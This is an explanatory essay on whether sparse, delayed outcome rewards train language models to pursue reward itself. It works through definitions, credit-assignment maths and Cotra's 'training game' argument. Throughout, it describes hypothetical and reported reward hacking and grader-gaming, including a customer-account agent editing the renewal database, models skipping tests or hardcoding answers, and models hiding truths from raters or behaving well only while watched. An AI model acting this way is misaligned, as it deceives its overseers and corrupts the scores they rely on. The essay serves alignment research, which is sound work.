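# Do sparse, delayed outcome rewards teach AI models to pursue reward itself?

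## What would it mean for a trained model to want reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard stage of the training that follows a language model's first pass through a large body of text, and says this stage uses fast-growing amounts of computing power. The paper adds that reinforcement learning can change behaviour and internal properties that the score does not explicitly target.

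Safety researchers have argued for years about whether a model trained on a score might end up pursuing the score itself, or the process that assigns it, and do the work only because it leads to a high score. The question is especially relevant to AI agents that work through a long task and receive a single score at the end, or weeks later, because that score doesn't show which of the agent's many actions earned it. But "wanting reward" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

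### Reinforcement learning in outline

Researchers call the trained model a *policy*, meaning a rule that turns what the model observes into actions. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, including the output of any tools it has used, and the action is the next stretch of text, which may be a command to another program. One complete attempt at a task is an *episode*. A *grader* gives each episode a numerical score, called the *reward*. The grader may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a second model that imitates human ratings, a person, or a business metric. In an *update*, the training algorithm uses the reward to slightly change the policy's internal weights, so that the actions in better-than-average episodes become more likely in similar situations and the actions in worse ones less likely.

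During training, the reward goes to the training algorithm, which is outside the model, so the model can go through thousands of updates without ever observing the reward. If such a model has beliefs about what earns reward, it must have got them elsewhere, such as from text about how companies train AI models or from clues in the tasks.

The designer's use of reward is easy to confuse with the model's. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Even if that is right, it concerns how someone might write a goal down, not what a policy trained on the signal will go on to pursue.

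Rewards also differ in how often and how late they arrive. A *dense* reward arrives at many points in an episode, as when a chess program gets a point for every captured piece. A *sparse* reward arrives rarely, in the extreme case only once, for the win or the loss. A *delayed* reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Sparse rewards are often delayed, but delayed rewards can also be frequent, as when an agent receives a score every day for work it did a month before. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. Such rewards are common in current practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) calls reinforcement learning the method of choice where the only feedback is a binary outcome, as in navigation, code generation and mathematical problem solving.

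### An agent that looks after customer accounts

Suppose a software company puts an AI agent in charge of customer accounts. The agent answers questions, notices when a customer has stopped using a feature, reports faults to the engineers and discusses prices. After 90 days the customer either renews the contract or leaves. The billing system writes a 1 or a 0 into a database, a training script reads the entry, and the training algorithm uses it to update the policy. Each episode covers one account for 90 days and includes perhaps several hundred messages and commands, but the agent receives only one reward for the whole episode.

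Suppose that training succeeds and renewals go up. The agent might be aiming at any of at least four things, each of which normally brings about the next: good service, the renewal, the recorded renewal figure, or the number used in the training update.

On an ordinary customer account, all four aims lead to the same conduct. An agent aiming at renewals serves customers well because well-served customers renew, and an agent aiming at the recorded figure does the same because a renewal puts a 1 in the database. Someone who watched ten thousand ordinary accounts could not tell these agents apart. Their conduct differs only when one step stops leading to the next, such as when good service doesn't bring a renewal or a renewal isn't recorded.

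| Situation | Aims at good service | Aims at renewal | Aims at the recorded figure | Aims at the number in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's product would suit the customer better | Tells the customer | Talks the customer into staying | Talks the customer into staying | Talks the customer into staying |
| The agent can edit the renewal database | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Writes a 1 | Writes a 1 |
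| The training script now reads a separate file, which the agent can also edit | Leaves both alone | Leaves both alone | Edits the database | Edits the file |

Alternatively, the agent may have no such target. It may have learned task-level heuristics, such as answering within the hour or mentioning the discount in week ten, that earn reward without the agent aiming at reward or even at renewal. Its behavior in the unusual cases would then depend on which heuristic the situation triggered.

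Small experiments have produced failures of this general type. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level (companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026), so the behaviour looked correct as long as the coin stayed there.

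Most people who speak of a model "wanting reward" mean the last two columns of the table, often without distinguishing them. In a reply under *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model to ask when training favours reasoning about reward, the author explicitly sets aside whether a model thinks of reward as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights, or as a number in some memory location. That is fine for many purposes, but looser wording can cover more than its user intends. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes reward-seekers as models that "come to care about whatever produces their reward", and the context makes clear that this means the grader. Read literally, though, the phrase would also fit an account agent that cares about renewals, because renewals produce its reward.

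### Two definitions

Two attempts to be more exact have shaped the debate, and they pick out different models.

The older is a test of choices. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also "reliably makes choices like 'reward but no task completion'" over choices like "task completion but no reward". Turner's illustration is pizza: such an agent would take the reward without eating the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. The agent need not contain any explicit representation of reward, or run any search for it. Only the choices count. (Turner set up the definition in order to argue that training does not, in general, produce agents that meet it.)

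The test for the account agent is whether it chooses a 1 in the database for a customer who has left over a 0 for a customer who has stayed. A reward optimizer reliably chooses the 1. But the tester has to decide what the task is. Suppose an agent aims at renewals and bullies customers into signing. If the task is renewal, the agent is not a reward optimizer, because it prefers a real signature to a false record. But the same agent chooses reward over the task whenever the two conflict if the task is good service. A clean test therefore has to separate reward from everything that usually accompanies it, and with four links in the chain, that takes more than one comparison.

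Højmark and colleagues, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, define reward-seeking in terms of a model's beliefs, as "the degree to which a model represents its grader" and "conditions its behavior ...". To make this measurable, they ask how far a model's behaviour is "causally sensitive to its beliefs about grader preferences". Behaviour is causally sensitive to a belief if the model would have acted differently had it believed something else. Whether the model mentions its grader doesn't settle this, because it may mention the grader while it reasons and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without ever mentioning it.

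Two copies of the account agent could serve the same customers and believe that the company wants the same thing from them, but hold different beliefs about their grader. One believes that its grader reads the renewal database, and the other believes that its grader reads a customer survey. If the first presses for signatures and the second for five-star ratings, they behave differently because of what they believe about the grader, and the agent is to that extent a reward-seeker. An *intent-aligned* model, one that acts on what its users or developers want, would treat the customers the same way in both cases. Højmark and colleagues tested real models on this principle by changing what the models believed.

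Højmark and colleagues' definition is a matter of degree, whereas Turner's sets a threshold. Their measure describes a model on a stated range of inputs, because a model might follow rough rules for pleasing users in ordinary chat yet reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. They use "grader" to mean the source of reward in training, the scorer in a test, or the monitor that watches a model in use, and they acknowledge that this is broader than earlier usage.

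It is easy to construct a case where the two definitions disagree. Suppose the company has a faulty old account-migration tool that always records a 1 when run, whatever the customer does, and the ordinary renewal form has stopped recording anything. Early in training, the agent ran the tool by accident, and the update made that action more likely. After many accounts, the agent runs the tool whenever it can, even when a customer is willing to renew and only needs the form. In these situations, it reliably chooses getting the record without the renewal over getting the renewal without the record, so it meets Turner's test. But it has no notion of a grader. It would still run the tool if it were given the belief that the grader now ignores the tool, so it scores zero on Højmark and colleagues' measure.

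An agent's behaviour can also depend heavily on its beliefs about the grader even though the agent fails Turner's test. For example, it might constantly consider what its grader checks and adjust the timing of its offers and the wording of its notes accordingly, but still refuse to record a renewal that never took place. A finding that models have become more sensitive to such beliefs therefore does not refute the prediction that they will not choose reward over the task, though it may reduce confidence in it.

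### Reward hacking is something else

"Reward hacking" describes behaviour, whatever the motive behind it. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes defines it as getting a high reward by strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a formal version, in which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy reward used in training leads to poor performance on the true reward that the designers care about. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The paper shows that proxies usually fail this condition. The renewal figure fails it because an agent that makes it difficult for customers to take their data elsewhere can raise renewals while lowering the quality of service.

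None of this requires a model to think about reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) gives the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent had no concept of a grader, but it learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. A language model can do something similar. Højmark and colleagues describe one that has learned to habitually mark difficult software tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about how anyone will score the result. In a case closer to that of the account agent, *When AI Plays for Points* (Smith, 2026) describes a customer-service system that earns points for closing tickets quickly and learns to close them before the customer's problem is solved.

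A model can also seek reward without hacking it, though this case is less familiar. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Alexander Meinke (2026) describes a model that notices it could make its code pass by writing the expected answers straight into the program. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly, and the output is what the designers wanted. If it had estimated a lower risk of being caught, the same reasoning would have led it to cheat, and it would have been both seeking reward and hacking it. A model that solves the problem without thinking about what scores well is neither seeking reward nor hacking it.

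Good behaviour cannot rule out reward-seeking. According to Meinke, competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and misbehave once they predict that graders are absent, hackable or imperfect. Hacking and reward-seeking are still probably linked in practice. Højmark and colleagues expect models with sophisticated hacks that carry over between tasks to be reward-seekers more often than models with one narrow trick.

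The term "reward hacking" is also harder to apply after training. Byrnes objects to using it when a released model lies or cheats while working for users, because a released model receives no reinforcement-learning reward. That is strictly correct, but Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by using "grader" in a wider sense, since a model can try to satisfy an overseer it only imagines. Meinke sometimes prefers "score-seeking" or "grader-sycophancy" for this reason.

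### Reward as an end and reward as a means

A model that pursues reward could be a *terminal* reward-seeker, which treats reward or its grader's approval as an end in itself, or an *instrumental* one, which pursues reward to get something else. For example, the account agent might have come to care about some goal of its own, and might earn high scores so that training leaves that goal unchanged or so that the company trusts it with more accounts.

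The definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both models that seek reward for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, because both act on their beliefs about what is rewarded while a grader is present. Their behaviour differs when the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about, because the instrumental seeker then has no reason to keep pleasing it. Asking the model which kind it is may not help. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question touching on reward with long reasoning about what the questioner really wanted to hear, so layered that it permitted nearly any interpretation.

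### Planning, and whether the reward process is part of the world

Two other distinctions are often treated as one. In the discussion under *Physics of RL*, the post's author distinguished taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. A commenter replied that this combines the question of whether the AI plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the reward process as fixed or as a part of the world that it could change. The answers vary independently, so there are four possible combinations. The commenter illustrated them with a health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The account agent can illustrate them too.

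| | Treats the reward process as part of the world | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Works out that the database decides its score, waits until nobody is checking, and edits it | Works out that customers who cannot move their data will renew, and spends the quarter making the data hard to move |
| **Does not plan ahead** | Once changed the database by accident, and the updates built this into a habit | Once left out the cancellation link by accident, and the updates built this into a habit |

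The contrast between "just doing what scores well" and "thinking about the score" compares the agent at the bottom right of this grid with the one at the top left, which differ in two ways. It leaves out the agent at the top right, which may be the most cunning of the four but never thinks about its score, and the agent at the bottom left, which tampers with its score without a plan.

When the task is renewal, Turner's test picks out the left-hand column, regardless of row. Højmark and colleagues' definition matches neither a row nor a column. It includes the planner at the top left but excludes the creature of habit below it, which has no beliefs about a grader. It also includes an agent that is hard to place on the grid, one that studies what its grader checks and plans accordingly but never tries to change the checks. Meinke's model that declines to cheat is an example. Like the agent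 at the top right, it treats the reward process as fixed, but unlike that agent, it thinks about the process all the time. Such an agent need not behave badly. *Physics of RL* allows that a reward-seeker could do perfectly well in unfamiliar situations if it came to ask what a hypothetical good grader would reward there.

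## How does a model learn from one reward at the end of a long task?

Whether training produces a model that pursues reward itself depends partly on how a training algorithm can use a single reward that arrives late. The account agent from earlier, for example, might make 200 decisions, such as when to call and what discount to offer, before it receives its only reward on day 90.

### The basic update

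Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Finding that direction without knowing how customers behave is difficult.

Write P(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces a particular episode τ, and R(τ) for the reward of that episode. The average reward is

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. A small change in the weights leaves R(τ) alone, because the grader gives identical episodes identical scores. Only the probabilities move, so the gradient of J (the list of its slopes, one per weight) is

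∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ).

Nobody can list every possible episode. But ∇P equals P ∇log P, by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over episodes that the policy itself generates:

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = average of R(τ) ∇log P(τ).

The algorithm can now estimate the gradient by running some episodes. One more simplification is available. The probability of an episode is a long product: the chance of the agent's first action, times the chance of the customer's response, times the chance of the agent's second action, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the customer's terms drop out because the agent's weights don't appear in them. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a after observing s, what remains is

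∇J = average of R × [∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(a₂₀₀ | s₂₀₀)].

This method is REINFORCE, which *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* (Sullivan, 2025) describes as the first and simplest policy-gradient method. Each term in the bracket is the change in weights that would make one of the agent's actions more likely. R is outside the bracket, so the same number multiplies all 200 terms. If the customer renews, the clever diagnosis on day 12 and the clumsy email on day 50 get equal credit. If the customer leaves, R is zero and the weights don't change.

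In a language model, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in every decision gets the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a length of 200 to 800 tokens for a grade-school math problem. For tasks from SWE-bench, a test of software repair, it gives 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, over 20 to 100 or more turns.

### Baselines, groups, discounts and critics

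Practitioners usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward, typically an estimate of the average reward, and call the difference the *advantage*. If 20% of accounts renew and the baseline is 0.2, each action in a successful episode gets +0.8 and each action in a failed one gets −0.2. This usually reduces how much individual updates vary around their average. It doesn't change the average itself, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount whichever action is taken has an average effect of zero.

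Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares repeated attempts at the same task. In the form given by *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), it calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of ten attempts succeed, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so actions in the successful attempts get an advantage of +2 and actions in the failed ones get −0.5. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With ten attempts per group, this happens to 11% of groups when the success rate is 20%, and to 90% when it is 1%. The method also requires a task that can be repeated. A software company cannot serve the same customer ten times from the same starting point, and if it groups different customers instead, the differences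 between them add noise.

Unlike those two techniques, *discounting* distinguishes between actions within an episode. It shrinks an action's credit for every step between the action and the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last of the 200 decisions gets full credit for the renewal and the first gets about 0.135 of it. Sullivan notes that this reduces variance but biases the agent towards near-term rewards. When the only reward comes at the end, later actions get more credit. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most methods treat recency as a sign of responsibility, so they reinforce whatever the agent did just before the outcome, even if a much earlier action caused it. An agent that saved the account in week one would get more credit for the invoice reminder in week twelve. In language-model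 training with checkable answers, the discount factor is typically 1, which means no discounting.

A *critic*, or learned value estimate, is a second model that predicts the final reward from the situation so far. The algorithm credits each action with the change in the prediction that follows it. If the critic is accurate, this is a better guide than the final reward alone, because the credit comes immediately and later luck doesn't affect it. But the critic must learn from the same late outcomes, and its errors bias the credit. Many systems compromise with generalised advantage estimation, which has a setting between 0 and 1. At 0, the algorithm relies on the critic's very next prediction, and at 1, it waits for the real outcome.

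Evidence on critics for language models is mixed. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO became unstable as interactions got longer, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic, stayed stable but learned more slowly because the critic needed time to warm up. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, reports instead that critics perform poorly in language-model training and that plain GRPO-style updates beat them. Episode length may explain some of the disagreement, since a critic helps more when the chance of success changes a lot during an episode.

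### One useful decision among 200

Suppose accounts renew 20% of the time, and one of 200 decisions, calling the customer's new administrator in the first week, raises the rate to 30%. The others make no difference. How many episodes does it take to detect the call's effect?

With n episodes that include the call and n that don't, the standard error of the difference in renewal rates is √(0.2 × 0.8/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n), or √(0.37/n). For the true difference of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, n must be 0.37/0.05², which is 148. Detecting the difference therefore takes about 150 episodes with the call and 150 without. If the agent makes the call in only one account out of twenty, the total rises from 300 to about 1,750.

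The same difficulty can be measured in bits. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, and at a 20% success rate it carries at most 0.72 bits (−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8). If half the episodes include the call, each outcome provides only about 0.01 bits of information on whether the call took place. The rest reflects the customer's budget, a rival's offer and everything else that affects renewal.

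*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same count for real training runs. In supervised learning, the model learns to predict every token of a text, so the amount of information it receives grows with the number of tokens. Policy gradients supply a roughly constant amount per episode. In one of the company's experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yielded at most 320,000 bits. The company then froze the model and trained only a small add-on of about 3 million numbers, the smallest its method allows, which worked as well as training the whole model. For agents, each bit also takes a lot of machine time. *T1* (2026), a project that trains agents to work at the command line, reports that one batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours of machine time and yields one bit per attempt.

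Such training can still be fast. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that language models often improve markedly within as few as ten updates. It explains that the few bits of information in the reward all bear on success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. The post adds that the model must already be close to a policy that works. An outcome reward can strengthen something the model sometimes does, but it could not teach a model language from scratch.

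### How incidental habits get in

A training algorithm doesn't wait for statistical significance. It applies every push it computes, including those on the 199 decisions that made no difference.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each decision is an independent coin flip with its own adjustable weight. After 300 episodes, the push towards making the call is about two standard errors. Chance alone pushes each of the 199 irrelevant decisions by about one standard error, and around nine of them by two or more. Combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, these random pushes come to about 14 standard errors, seven times the useful push. For example, if the agent happened to open its messages with a joke in the accounts that renewed, it will learn to joke more often.

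More data helps because the push on jokes is as likely to go down as up in the next batch, while the push on the call stays in the same direction. The average random push shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so it takes about 15,000 episodes before all the noise together is no larger than the one useful push. Averaging can still fail if chance makes a habit nearly certain early on, because the agent then stops trying the alternative and further episodes can no longer correct the habit.

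Some habits don't average out, because they are tied to something that does help. Soubki and colleagues showed this with a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. They also gave the actions a trait that the reward ignored, and varied its correlation with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The changes closely matched the predictions of the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that uses a trait's covariance with reproductive success to predict how the trait's average will change. If the account agent's best diagnoses always come in a long, apologetic style, training will produce more apologies. Collecting more episodes will only strengthen the tendency, unless the agent sometimes diagnoses well without apologising.

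### What the update can and cannot tell apart

Equal credit within a single episode does not show which actions caused the outcome. *VICT* (2026), a proposal for tracing credit through long agent tasks, notes that a shared advantage cannot separate actions that changed the situation from "merely co-occurring" ones.

Training can better identify which actions affect the reward over many episodes, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. Given the same history, only chance decides whether it calls the administrator, so each decision is a small randomised experiment and the average update reflects the call's actual effect. Old records collected in some other way lack this protection. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden factor always determines the action, and shows that the same records of text, actions and rewards fit both a world where the action helps and one where it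 hurts.

However, the experiment compares actions, not the reasons behind them. One version of the agent might call because a new administrator probably needs help, and another because early calls improve the renewal figure. Both gain the same ten percentage points from the call. The update strengthens whatever internal computation produced the call. It also strengthens the reasoning written before the call, because a language model's written reasoning also consists of actions. The update depends on which computations were active in successful episodes, not on why they helped. Training can favour one reason over the other only if the two lead to different actions in some training episode and the difference affects the score.

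### Adding a 90-day wait

Now suppose the company trains in batches of 300 accounts and must wait 90 days for each account's outcome. The delay doesn't make an outcome less informative, and the company can run all 300 accounts at once and learn about the call in one quarter. But it can update the policy only about four times a year, so 15,000 episodes would take more than twelve years.

Running all 15,000 accounts at once would cut this to 90 days, but would still produce only one update. Sullivan explains that a policy gradient is valid only near the policy that collected the data, and that large steps can ruin an agent's performance. The company could instead start a new batch every week, but each result would come from a policy about thirteen updates old. PPO and similar methods correct for modest differences by comparing an action's probability under the new and old policies, and limit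 how much any one action can contribute. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, stale data harms training much more for language models than it did for the game-playing agents of the previous decade.

Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature often confuses delay with sparsity, and they distinguish two sources of delay. An early action may lead to reward only if the right actions follow, as a key is useful only to an agent that later opens the door. Or the result may be slow to appear. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) attributes slow learning to how few behaviours reach a reward at all. In its simplified mathematical model, varied training situations can reduce the problem because learning makes the reward easier to reach, much as a planned sequence of easier tasks would.

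An earlier line of research tried to remove the delay. *RUDDER* (2018) trained a network to predict an episode's total reward from the record so far, then gave each step the change in that prediction as an immediate reward. In one set of tests, when the delay rose from 10 steps to 50, a method that waited for the final outcome took almost seven times as long to learn, while RUDDER's learning time stayed roughly level. Later methods simplified the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) recounts that one of them spreads the total evenly over all the steps, so every step again gets equal credit. RUDDER's approach also depends on the predictor. If an early sign of success makes the prediction jump, the step where the sign appears gets credit that belongs to the steps that caused it.

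### How noise grows with length

Researchers agree that longer episodes make learning harder, but they give different rates, and the differences come mostly from what they hold fixed.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the REINFORCE formula. The bracket in that formula is a sum of random terms, one per token, so its variance grows with length as a random walk's does, and the final reward then multiplies the whole sum. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives roughly linear growth in this part of the variance, under stated assumptions. Growth is not always linear, though. Zhang's survey states that no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the terms in the sum correlate. This is safer than the survey's earlier claim that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times worse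 for a 100-turn task than for a single-turn one. In the coin-flip example, extra irrelevant decisions would not make the call harder to detect, but they would add to the total noise, which matters in a real network because decisions share weights.

The number of episodes needed to learn a task grows exponentially with its length if every step has to go right. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with n required sub-steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, so the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The useful signal shrinks in proportion to pⁿ but the noise only in proportion to √(pⁿ), so the signal-to-noise ratio also falls in proportion to √(pⁿ). If p is 0.9, the success rate drops from 35% for ten sub-steps to 0.5% for fifty, and an equally clear signal takes about 68 times as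 many episodes. In an illustrative simulation, Fu and colleagues needed more than 12 million samples to see one success. *h1* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified model, and proves that training on gradually longer tasks avoids the exponential growth. Rewards for partial progress can also avoid it.

Jiang and colleagues identify another problem, which affects GRPO in particular. GRPO's baseline is the average success rate from the start of the task, but the chance of success changes along the way. Suppose a customer promises on day 60 to renew, raising the chance of success to 95%. Every later action still gets +0.8 when the renewal goes through, although the outcome was by then only 0.05 better than expected. In an experiment with agents that searched for information over several turns, the gap between the fixed baseline and the actual chance of success could grow large as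 the number of turns increased. Jiang and colleagues show that in extreme cases, using such a baseline can be noisier than using no baseline.

This noise can destabilize training. Li and colleagues observed models that improved for hundreds of updates and then collapsed as the size of the gradient surged. When they replaced the group average with a baseline that varies from token to token, groups of four attempts matched the performance of groups of 32, which is good evidence that variance had been limiting performance. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports a more severe failure with REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the model scored 0.327 before training and zero after 80 updates. The paper attributes the collapse to variance that grows exponentially with length, but its formula is a plain sum of later rewards. If those rewards are bounded, the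 variance of the sum can grow no faster than the square of the length, so the evidence for the collapse is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

### Policies that succeed equally often

With enough episodes, an agent can learn which actions raise its score despite the noise. More episodes do not help in the same way when two policies score the same. Pignatelli and colleagues call a set of policies with equal expected reward in every situation a *null space*. On ordinary accounts, an agent that aims at renewals and one that aims at the recorded figure belong to such a set.

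If two strategies both renew 30% of accounts, outcomes alone can't show which one a model is using. Even if one reaches 31%, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 17,000 episodes of each. The training update can still favour one of two equally successful strategies if the model starts out using it more often. Suppose a model begins by using one strategy in 20% of its episodes and an equally successful one in 5%. Under a standard policy gradient with one adjustable weight per strategy, the update raises the first strategy's weight four times as much, because that strategy produces four times as many successes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer dynamics".

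*Physics of RL* argues that more varied training favours reward-seeking, while sceptics expect models to learn habits and goals specific to their tasks. The sparse reward alone can't settle this disagreement, because it does little to determine which of several equally successful policies a model will learn.

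## Why might late, sparse rewards favour a model that thinks about reward?

Some researchers expect training to favour one strategy in the long run, which is to work out what the grader will reward and then do it. Different writers have defended different parts of the case. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable model that aims at reward scores at least as well as a model with any other aim.
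2. When feedback is scarce, a model that can predict its score can use the prediction to guide its work during the episode.
3. Every task provides evidence about a strategy that the model uses everywhere, whereas only one type of task provides evidence about a habit specific to that type.
4. Language models already know about graders and training from their reading.
5. So training updates build up the general strategy of aiming at reward.

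### Does aiming at reward earn the most reward?

Cotra (2022) gives an influential defence of the first premise in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Her essay follows an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex to do any work a scientist could do at a computer. The company bases Alex's rewards on human ratings and automatic measures such as game scores. Cotra argues that Alex would learn to "play the training game", meaning it would make its behaviour look as good as possible to its trainers and knowingly disregard their intent wherever that intent conflicts with getting reward.

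Cotra argues that training favours a model that thinks about reward over an honest one because raters make mistakes. If raters hold a false belief, a model that knows better gets more reward for repeating the belief than for correcting it. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex, her hypothetical model, in the 1400s. If Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored better by hiding this. Raters also tend to neglect rare disasters, so a model that runs a supply chain could raise its score by improving daily efficiency while weakening protection against occasional shortages. An honest model loses reward in every such case. More thoughtful raters would make these cases rarer, but the best-scoring strategy would then be to look for the mistakes they still make. According to Cotra, an honest model can at best match the score of a model that seeks reward,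 and only if training contains no situation in which a model could realise that dishonesty would get more reward.

A tie in reward supports the argument much less than a win would, because training favours neither strategy when they score equally. Cotra suspects that playing the training game would still be the more likely result, but she doesn't defend that view in her essay. Højmark and colleagues also claim only that competent reward-seekers may score "just as well" as intent-aligned models. So on this premise, reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader is wrong and the model can tell.

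Thinking about the grader can also lower a model's reward, which the premise leaves out. If a trick would fool the account agent's grader in 2% of episodes, a model that always spots the trick gains at most two percentage points. If its reasoning about the grader uses up time or leads it to wrong guesses, and this spoils 3% of the other episodes, it ends up behind a model that just looked after the customers. Højmark and colleagues note that current frontier models are sometimes mistaken about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, although the researchers expect further training to reduce these mistakes.

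*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on how training selects among motives, lists speed as a possible advantage of simple habits tied to particular contexts. But it also notes that a reward-seeker could use the same quick habits for routine work and think about reward only when something unusual happens. Seeking reward may therefore slow a very capable model only slightly, though a weaker model could easily be unable to limit its thinking about reward in this way.

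### Guidance from a predicted score

The account agent's only reward arrives on day 90, too late to help it decide what to do on day 12. But a model that can predict how the account will turn out can compare two plans on day 12 and choose the better one. The agent's own prediction changes what it does, whereas a critic's prediction only helps to assign credit afterwards.

Good predictions also make the rare rewards more useful for training. With ten attempts per GRPO group and a 2% success rate, only 18% of groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If the agent's predictions raise its success rate to 10%, the share with a success rises to 65%. The updates also strengthen the reasoning that produced the predictions.

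All of this requires a predictable grader. A programmer who reads a specification can guess most of what a hidden test suite will check, and so can a language model. A renewal is much harder to predict because it depends on the customer's budget and on offers from rivals. Suppose the agent has two plans for each account, one that leads to renewal 30% of the time and another that leads to it 20%. If it chooses at random, 25% of accounts renew. If it identifies the better plan four times out of five, 28% do. But if a mistaken theory of customers leads it to the better plan only two times out of five, 24% do, which is worse than choosing at random.

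Scarce feedback makes this problem worse. A model that receives few rewards has few chances to correct mistaken predictions about what earns them, so it must rely mainly on what it had already learned. The premise is therefore most convincing when rewards are rare but easy to predict, as with hidden software tests, and least convincing when they are rare and depend on unusual criteria.

The prediction doesn't have to be about reward, either, because on ordinary accounts, predicting the renewal works as well as predicting the record of it. Scarce feedback clearly favours the ability to predict results, but a model can be good at that without any notion of a grader.

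### Pooled evidence

If an agent trains on 50 types of task, with six episodes of each, it gets 300 data points on a strategy it can use on every task, but six on a habit that applies to only one type.

Suppose the agent uses the shared strategy in half of its episodes, and the strategy raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. With 150 episodes with the strategy and 150 without, the difference is about two standard errors, as it was for the call to the new administrator. For a local habit with the same benefit, there are only three episodes with the habit and three without, so the difference is less than 0.3 standard errors. The habit would have to raise the success rate from 20% to about 83% to stand out as clearly as the shared strategy.

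The same arithmetic applies to the training updates. Over the 300 episodes, the average push towards the shared strategy adds up to 50 times the push towards any one local habit, while the random pushes add up to only about seven times those on a single habit. The strategy can therefore become established before the average push towards most of the habits outweighs the random ones.

Language models seem to learn from text in a similar way. Cotra observes that a model could predict a narrow kind of text, such as *New York Times* wedding announcements, by memorising examples, but needs general principles, such as how causes lead to effects, to predict many kinds accurately. She expects varied, difficult reinforcement-learning tasks to favour general principles too. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the comparison to motives. A model facing an unfamiliar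 task has no suitable habit but may know which actions would score well, and each such task shifts it towards the general motive of seeking reward.

The calculation assumes that the strategy helps everywhere. If thinking about the grader raises success by ten points on 30 types of task and lowers it by ten points on the other 20, the average benefit is only two points, and detecting it takes more than twenty times as many episodes. The calculation also assumes that the model thinks about graders in the same way internally across settings. If its reasoning about software tests has little in common with its reasoning about customers, evidence that the strategy works in one setting adds little to the evidence in the other. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model studied at the AI company Anthropic that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but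 behaved well in conversation, which is some evidence that a motive can stay confined to one setting.

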